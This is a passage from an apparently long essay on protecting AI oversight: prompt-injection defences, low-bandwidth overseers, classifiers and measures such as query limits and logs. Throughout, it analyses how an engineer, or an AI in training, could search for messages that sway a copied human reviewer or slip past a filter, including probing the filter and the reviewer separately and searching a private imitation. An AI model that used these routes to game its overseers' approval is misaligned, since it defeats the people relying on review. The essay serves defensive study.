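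### Planners that never read untrusted text

Some developers now separate decisions from untrusted text to address a more immediate problem, prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant that reads it follows them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models to prevent this.

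The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but it can't send emails or use any other tool. The first model never sees these values, so its program refers to them by name, much as a copy passes on a pointer without following it. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that breaks a security policy. For example, it can stop the program from sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

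On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL typically used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended system.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system called FIDES. Its planning model also handles untrusted text through variables, and it can query a separate model about the text. The separate model's output is restricted to a set form, such as yes or no. This leaves an attacker very little room to pass instructions back to the planning model, for the same reason that Christiano's yes-or-no questions do.

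These systems resemble meta-execution only in structure. They don't contain copies of a person, so their results don't measure how hard it is to sway one. They protect the plan, but the laboratory also has to protect a judgement. The laboratory could write the plan for a review in advance, with steps such as finding the monitoring logs, checking that they cover the whole run and rejecting the proposal if they don't. The words "approve this immediately" in a request could not change those steps. But some model would still have to read the logs and decide whether they were convincing, and the engineer could aim his message at that model. If it wrongly decided that they were, the rest of the system would follow the plan correctly and approve the run.

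CaMeL's fixed plan also makes it hard to handle tasks where the right next step depends on what the untrusted text contains, as when a user asks it to do whatever an email requests. Reviewing is often like this, because a good reviewer's second question depends on what she found in the proposal. Meta-execution lets copies look at small pieces and decide what to ask next, which gives the engineer back some influence over the plan. It would also take far more than three times as much computation, since it replaces one reading of a request with hundreds or thousands of questions.

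## Filtering inputs and limiting access

Meta-execution lets a group of copies decide how much of a request each member reads. A laboratory can be stricter and decide in advance which inputs any copy may receive. If it checks every approved input, the engineer has nothing left to search for, at least against a single copy. But the copy may need a wider range of inputs to do its job than the laboratory can check.

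### A copy that reads only approved inputs

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), called this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. The overseer is the person, or copy of a person, whose judgement the system relies on. In the high-bandwidth version, she has 15 minutes to a day for each task and can read as much of the material as time allows. In the low-bandwidth version, she can read only inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers she gets from other copies, although she can pass on other material without looking at it.

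Saunders took the size of the set from Christiano's earlier estimates that $10^8$ random questions were fairly safe and $10^{30}$ were not. Christiano pictured someone like an AI researcher who knew about all the problems he and his colleagues could think of. Christiano wasn't sure where between the two figures attacks would start to appear. Saunders worked out roughly how much a copy could see at each size.

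| What the copy sees | With $10^8$ possible inputs | With $10^{30}$ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A greyscale picture with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |

The last row looks too generous, because a choice among $10^8$ inputs carries about 26.6 bits of information, or fewer than 2.7 bits for each of ten words. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, or five to six bits per word. By his estimate, the copy could read about five words with the smaller set and 18 with the larger one. The engineer's eight-word request from the previous section would be too long for the smaller set.

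Christiano's figures count random draws, while Saunders's count the members of a set. The two are connected through $\mu(Q)$, the probability that Christiano's random process produces the query $Q$. Suppose the laboratory approves a set $A$ of all the queries with a probability of at least $10^{-8}$. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

$$1\ \ge\ \sum_{Q\in A}\mu(Q)\ \ge\ |A|\times 10^{-8},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |A|\le 10^8.$$

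Every query in this set should appear at least once in $10^8$ draws on average, so the set contains the questions Christiano felt fairly safe about.

A laboratory could test a set of this size directly. At the earlier rate of 200,000 queries a year, one tester would need 500 years. A copy that answers 1,000 queries a second would finish in just over a day, and people could then focus on the answers that look wrong. Christiano thought testers could do this work alongside the collection of training data. He would have been surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and he expected they could strengthen her against any they did find. Testing $10^{30}$ inputs would take about 30 trillion years, even at a billion queries a second.

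The set has to cover everything that can affect the copy's answer, including earlier messages in the conversation. An engineer who can send six messages, each chosen from $10^8$ options, can produce $10^{48}$ different conversations. To keep the total at $10^8$, the laboratory would have to limit each message to about 21 choices. Rewinding would no longer help him, because the testers would already have examined every state he could reach.

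### Replacing the copy with a table

Once the set of approved inputs is this small, the laboratory can record the copy's answer to each one and then look up the answers instead of running the copy. With 100 characters per answer, a table for $10^8$ inputs would take up only about 10 gigabytes. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many lookups in such a table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

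Using the table as a reviewer has some advantages. Several people can discuss a difficult entry for as long as they like and correct it if the copy got it wrong. An attacker learns nothing new about any single entry from resets and rewinds, but could still look for a harmful combination of entries, as in the earlier example where copies each followed a definition correctly and concluded that an unmonitored run was monitored.

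But the table lacks the flexibility that made the researcher worth copying. It has no answer for a question that isn't in it, even if the only difference is a spelling mistake that a person would read past. The laboratory could add misspelt versions of each question, and extra questions to check that nothing has gone wrong, but somebody has to anticipate each kind of problem. Dai pointed out that Christiano's approach had attracted people partly because the system would learn to reason as humans do, so researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every problem beforehand. With a table, they would have to do much of that work. Saunders similarly noted that in the low-bandwidth version, people first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns that reasoning.

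Another option is to train a person with a manual on how to break questions down. She would act as a compressed version of a table too large to write out. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word strings. Nobody could list a translation for every ten-word sentence, but a trained translator can handle almost any of them. Unlike a table, she can also notice a typing error or a strange question, though she is less likely to if she sees only a few words at a time.

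The laboratory now relies on the team that wrote the table or the manual. The equivalence argument was based on the researcher's record, which shows little about how well a team can write rules for combining tiny pieces.

### What the copy can do only with the whole sentence

A person who sees only small pieces of an input can lose abilities that depend on seeing more of it, such as translation. Someone who has read thousands of French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new one without being able to explain how, but only if she reads the sentence itself. *Poser un lapin* means to stand someone up, but a group of copies that looked up one word at a time would translate it as "put down a rabbit". Christiano accepted that after enough rounds of amplification, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary.

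In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that the same thing would happen to more important skills. To help someone, a person has to work out what a request means, what the other person values and when to leave the decision to them. The researcher couldn't write down much of what she uses to do this. Natural language also contains many ambiguities that a reader with a shallow understanding misses. A colleague who writes "I can't recommend this run too highly" might mean that it is excellent or that he has reservations. The researcher could probably tell from the rest of his message, while a copy that saw only those words might choose one reading without realising there was another. Dai expected a low-bandwidth overseer to be too literal and lack independent judgement.

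The laboratory can tell its copies to review cautiously and reject anything unclear, but that helps only if they recognise when something is unclear.

Christiano proposed breaking tasks down anyway and accepting the loss. This would leave what he called an "impoverished overseer", which could answer only the billion most common queries. He thought the important question was whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by working together. The copies wouldn't have to know French if they could learn to use dictionaries and human translators safely, and the system could store what it learned from these sources.

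Christiano gave a similar answer about recognising images, based on a game that Saunders quotes him describing. Two players try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and supports this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that an honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a group of copies could follow the same claims in the opposite direction, from pixels to "cat". But three informal rounds are a small test. The players had also seen the whole picture, so they knew which claims to make, while the group would have to find those claims itself.

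Dai doubted that outside help would solve the problem. If the system shows an outside translator large pieces of text, it might expose her to an attack and then learn from her corrupted answers. If it shows her small pieces, she can't use her full knowledge either. He also saw little advantage in having literal-minded copies do this learning when ordinary machine learning could do it directly. Christiano agreed that outside information brings risks as well as benefits, but he thought his proposal might at least keep those risks separate from the system's training. A commenter on Dai's post suspected that overseers who saw more would be more capable but less secure, and wasn't sure whether any amount of access would make them both capable and secure enough.

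Christiano didn't expect the weakened overseer to be good at understanding people at first. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would get better at this as more copies worked together, without ever working against human control. He thought that if amplification succeeded at all, there was about an even chance it would use a core people understood explicitly rather than a messier one learned from humans. He also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his approach.

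Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, meaning that it probably couldn't keep up with AI systems whose developers took less care. Dai recalled that Christiano was evenly split between the high- and low-bandwidth versions when he last gave his view. A rough calculation supports Hubinger's concern. A hundred-page proposal has perhaps 40,000 words, so if each copy reads five words, reading it once would take 8,000 copies. More copies would then have to combine what those copies found, and nobody knows how many.

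The laboratory might preserve more of the overseer's ability by using a high-bandwidth group once, in a controlled setting, to write the instructions for a low-bandwidth group. The high-bandwidth group, which is more vulnerable, would then see far fewer inputs, although any mistake it made would affect every later review. Christiano also thought it might be possible to keep a high-bandwidth overseer and make the distilled model safe directly. Saunders added that high-bandwidth oversight could be used for limited tasks over a limited period while people looked for something better.

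### Blocking suspicious inputs

Hubinger preferred to filter strange inputs. A filter blocks only what it flags as suspicious, rather than everything the laboratory hasn't checked, as an approved set does. It is usually a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "harmless" and "attack". The copy can then read whole proposals again, so the laboratory keeps her skills, but it can no longer be sure that someone has tested everything the copy reads.

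Suppose that one message in a million would sway the copy and that a filter catches 99% of such messages. If the filter's misses are independent of what sways the copy, only one message in 100 million both sways it and gets through. An engineer who tries messages at random now needs 100 million attempts on average instead of a million. The filter has added

$$\log_2 100\approx 6.6\text{ bits}$$

to the difficulty of the search.

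This assumes that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message. If it has a fresh 1% chance of missing an attack each time, the engineer can keep resending a message he knows would work. It will get through after about 100 attempts on average, and 300 attempts give him a 95% chance. The laboratory can prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it when the same message returns.

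The filter adds much less protection if the engineer can test messages on the filter and the copy separately. He still needs about a million tries to find a message that sways the copy without the filter. He can then look for a version of it that the filter lets through. If one version in 100 passes, and half of those still sway the copy, he needs about 200 more tries. Write $p$ for the share of messages that sway the copy, $m$ for the share of versions the filter misses and $s$ for the share of those that still work. The average number of tries changes from

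$$\frac{1}{p\,m}=100{,}000{,}000\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{m\,s}=1{,}000{,}200.$$

An attacker who can query the filter and the imitation separately can overcome one obstacle at a time, much as rewinding the imitation lets him win an argument one step at a time. The laboratory can make this harder by keeping the filter private and returning the same refusal whichever system rejected the input, but honest engineers would then get less useful feedback.

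A filter also blocks harmless requests. If it wrongly stops one request in 1,000, and one request in a million is an attack, it will stop about 1,000 harmless requests for every attack. But a reviewer who handles 12,000 requests a year would see only about 12 false alarms. The laboratory could send flagged requests to the researcher with a warning and let her decide, so a false alarm would take a few minutes of her time rather than make an engineer lose his project.

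AI companies already use classifiers to stop people from getting help with serious harm, such as making chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, built by Anthropic. Its researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from it, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on those examples. Of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels.

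Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute. A lightweight classifier checks all the traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, and the system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used about one fortieth as much compute as the baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the protected model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally succeed far more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest.

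The laboratory shouldn't expect a filter for its reviewer to work as well as Anthropic's classifiers, which look for forbidden subjects and can also check the model's answer for dangerous instructions. A manipulative proposal may not mention anything forbidden, because honest proposals also discuss deadlines, accidents and gaps in monitoring. Checking the copy's answer would help little, since "approved" looks the same whether the engineer used evidence or flattery to get it.

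Good training examples are also hard to find. If the researcher decides which messages count as attacks, the filter will miss the ones she misses, such as the sombre paragraphs about past accidents that reassure both her and her copy. Testers could avoid some of this by labelling messages according to how they wrote them. A message built around a claim its writer knew to be false is manipulative even if the researcher finds it convincing. The filter would still learn to catch only the kinds of manipulation that the testers thought of.

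### Restoring what a reset removes

A filter judges messages one at a time, but much of the researcher's safety comes from the way earlier attempts affect later ones. The laboratory can recreate some of these effects in the system around the copy, and it can also make the copy less predictable. These measures differ in which of the searches described earlier they affect.

| Measure | Search it hinders most | Search it hardly affects | Main cost |
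|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | An engineer trying many messages | Someone with stolen weights | Delays, and too few verdicts for training |
| Logs of near-identical requests | An engineer's repeated attempts, or a habit spreading through training | Someone with stolen weights | Staff time, and a store of confidential proposals |
| Memory across sessions | An engineer who depends on resets | Someone with stolen weights | New states that nobody has tested |
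| Fresh randomness | Anyone relying on a lucky result | Anyone with a message that always works | Repeated runs and more borderline rejections |
| Rewording inputs | A guided search for odd strings | A search for persuasive ideas | Errors in the new wording |
| Varied copies | A search that exploits one model's flaws | A search for weaknesses most people share | More training and more people to trust |
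| Secret weights | A private search on the attacker's own computers | An engineer or AI with ordinary access | Less scrutiny from outsiders |

#### Query limits

An engineer limited to 20 requests per working day can send about 5,000 a year. If one message in a million would sway the copy, the engineer has about a 0.5% chance of finding one in a year. But if 200 engineers and AI agents with the same limit share their results, the chance that at least one of them finds such a message is about 63%, so the laboratory needs to limit total requests as well as requests per user.

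A limit of 5,000 messages does not stop the six-step plan, which takes about 60 attempts with rewinding. The laboratory can refuse to let users rewind the copy. Without rewinding, the plan takes about a million conversations, and honest engineers lose little, since they could never rewind the real researcher.

An AI that trains on the copy's scores is much harder to limit, because it may need millions of them. Christiano noted that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the AI, the developer must consult it less than a tenth as often to keep the cost manageable. Hubinger mentioned that developers could train a cheaper model to stand in for the overseer between consultations. But the AI would then learn to satisfy the cheaper model, which would have its own weaknesses as well as those it learned from the copy.

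#### Logs

A program can compare each new request with earlier ones and alert someone when an engineer submits many versions of the same proposal. This gives him back the risk of losing access that he would face with the researcher. The risk has to be large compared with his chance of success. If one message in a million would work and a failed attempt has only a one in 100,000 chance of ending his access, his chance of eventually succeeding is still

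$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-5}}\approx 9\%.$$

Honest engineers also resubmit proposals after fixing them, so someone has to read the revisions to check whether the plan has improved or only the wording has changed.

Logs are one of the few measures here that help when training finds an exploit by accident. In the earlier example, the sombre paragraph appears in about 0.8% of the AI's proposals after 13 rounds of training. In a batch of 10,000 proposals, the copy would approve all 80 or so that contain the paragraph and half of the rest. Chance alone would produce 80 approvals out of 80 about once in $10^{24}$ batches, so a program could check millions of phrases in the logs and still flag this one. The laboratory would then have seven rounds to act before the paragraph appeared in half of all proposals. The program would also flag genuine monitoring logs, which win approval just as reliably,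 so a person would have to decide which of the flagged patterns should win approval.

The copy may also object to what it reads. One defender of schemes like Christiano's pointed out that the people who judge an AI's outputs are part of an organisation, so they would report a model that kept sending them bribes or threats, and the developers would discuss the difficult cases with them. A copy can make similar reports only if its software sends them to someone other than the engineer.

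#### Memory

An AI in training learns from every score, while the copy starts over each time. Dai suggested narrowing this gap by giving the overseer access to the past training data. Christiano replied that the overseer could look for patterns in that data, but he saw no obvious way to guarantee that it would find everything the AI had learned.

A much simpler memory would help against an engineer. A note such as "ninth request for this run, eight rejected" gives the copy information the researcher would already have. But each note creates new states for the testers to check, and ten yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by 1,024. If the copy writes longer notes, an engineer can try to influence their content to prepare the copy for a later request. A copy that remembers eight refusals might also give in to the ninth request, as a tired person would.

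The laboratory can avoid most of these problems by storing the history outside the copy and showing the copy only a short summary in a fixed format. Someone who runs a stolen copy can leave the summary blank, but when they send their message to the laboratory, its copy will see the real summary with the message.

#### Randomness, rewording and varied copies

With fresh randomness, each run of the copy makes its own random choices, which users can't select or save. If the laboratory has a second run confirm every approval, those obtained by luck will rarely pass, although a message that always works still will. Extra runs also reject more requests from honest engineers. A borderline request that the researcher would approve seven times in ten passes two runs 49% of the time and three runs 34% of the time.

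The laboratory can also have another model rewrite each request before the copy receives it. This should defeat most attacks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, including those an attacker found using the gradients of a stolen copy. It does little against a threat or a misleading argument, because a good rewording preserves the meaning. The rewriting model reads the original text, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. It will also make ordinary mistakes. If it distorts one fact in 1,000, about 18% of proposals with 200 facts will contain at least one error, and an error might make a safe plan look unsafe or an unsafe plan look safe.

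How the laboratory makes the copies determines which weaknesses using several of them protects against. Copies of the same researcher from separate training runs should differ in some of the flaws added by training, but they will share the weaknesses inherited from her. Copies of different people can differ in both. If each of two copies is swayed by one message in a million, and their weaknesses are unrelated, only one message in a trillion sways both. If a tenth of the messages that sway the first also sway the second, one in ten million sways both, so a modest overlap removes most of the benefit.

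Requiring more copies to agree also increases rejections. If each of three copies wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals, and their mistakes are independent, together they will reject about 14%. The laboratory would also need several people whose judgement it trusts and enough records of their work to train on. As with the filter, the laboratory shouldn't show an engineer each copy's verdict, or he could persuade one copy at a time.

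#### Secret weights

Most of these measures depend on the laboratory controlling the computers that run the copy, so someone with the weights can avoid them. Securing the weights is therefore the most important measure against an outsider. It does not stop an AI in training or an engineer, because both can search without having the weights.

Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might find weaknesses before an attacker does. The laboratory could let a few of them work on its own computers, where it can record what they try.

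Training a new copy of the researcher every few months could also make a stolen one go out of date. A message that exploited a flaw from the old copy's training might then fail, but one that exploited the researcher's own weakness would probably still work, because the new copy would have learned that weakness from her again.

An attacker may not need to steal anything, because an engineer who collects the copy's verdicts and reasons could train a rough imitation of it and search that in private. Researchers built their models in a similar way in the experiments on steering people's choices, using records of how people had behaved. Messages that work on his imitation may fail on the laboratory's copy, just as success with simulated residents didn't predict which method would work best on people. But he could make his early mistakes where nobody would log them, and save his limited queries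 to the laboratory's copy for the most promising messages.
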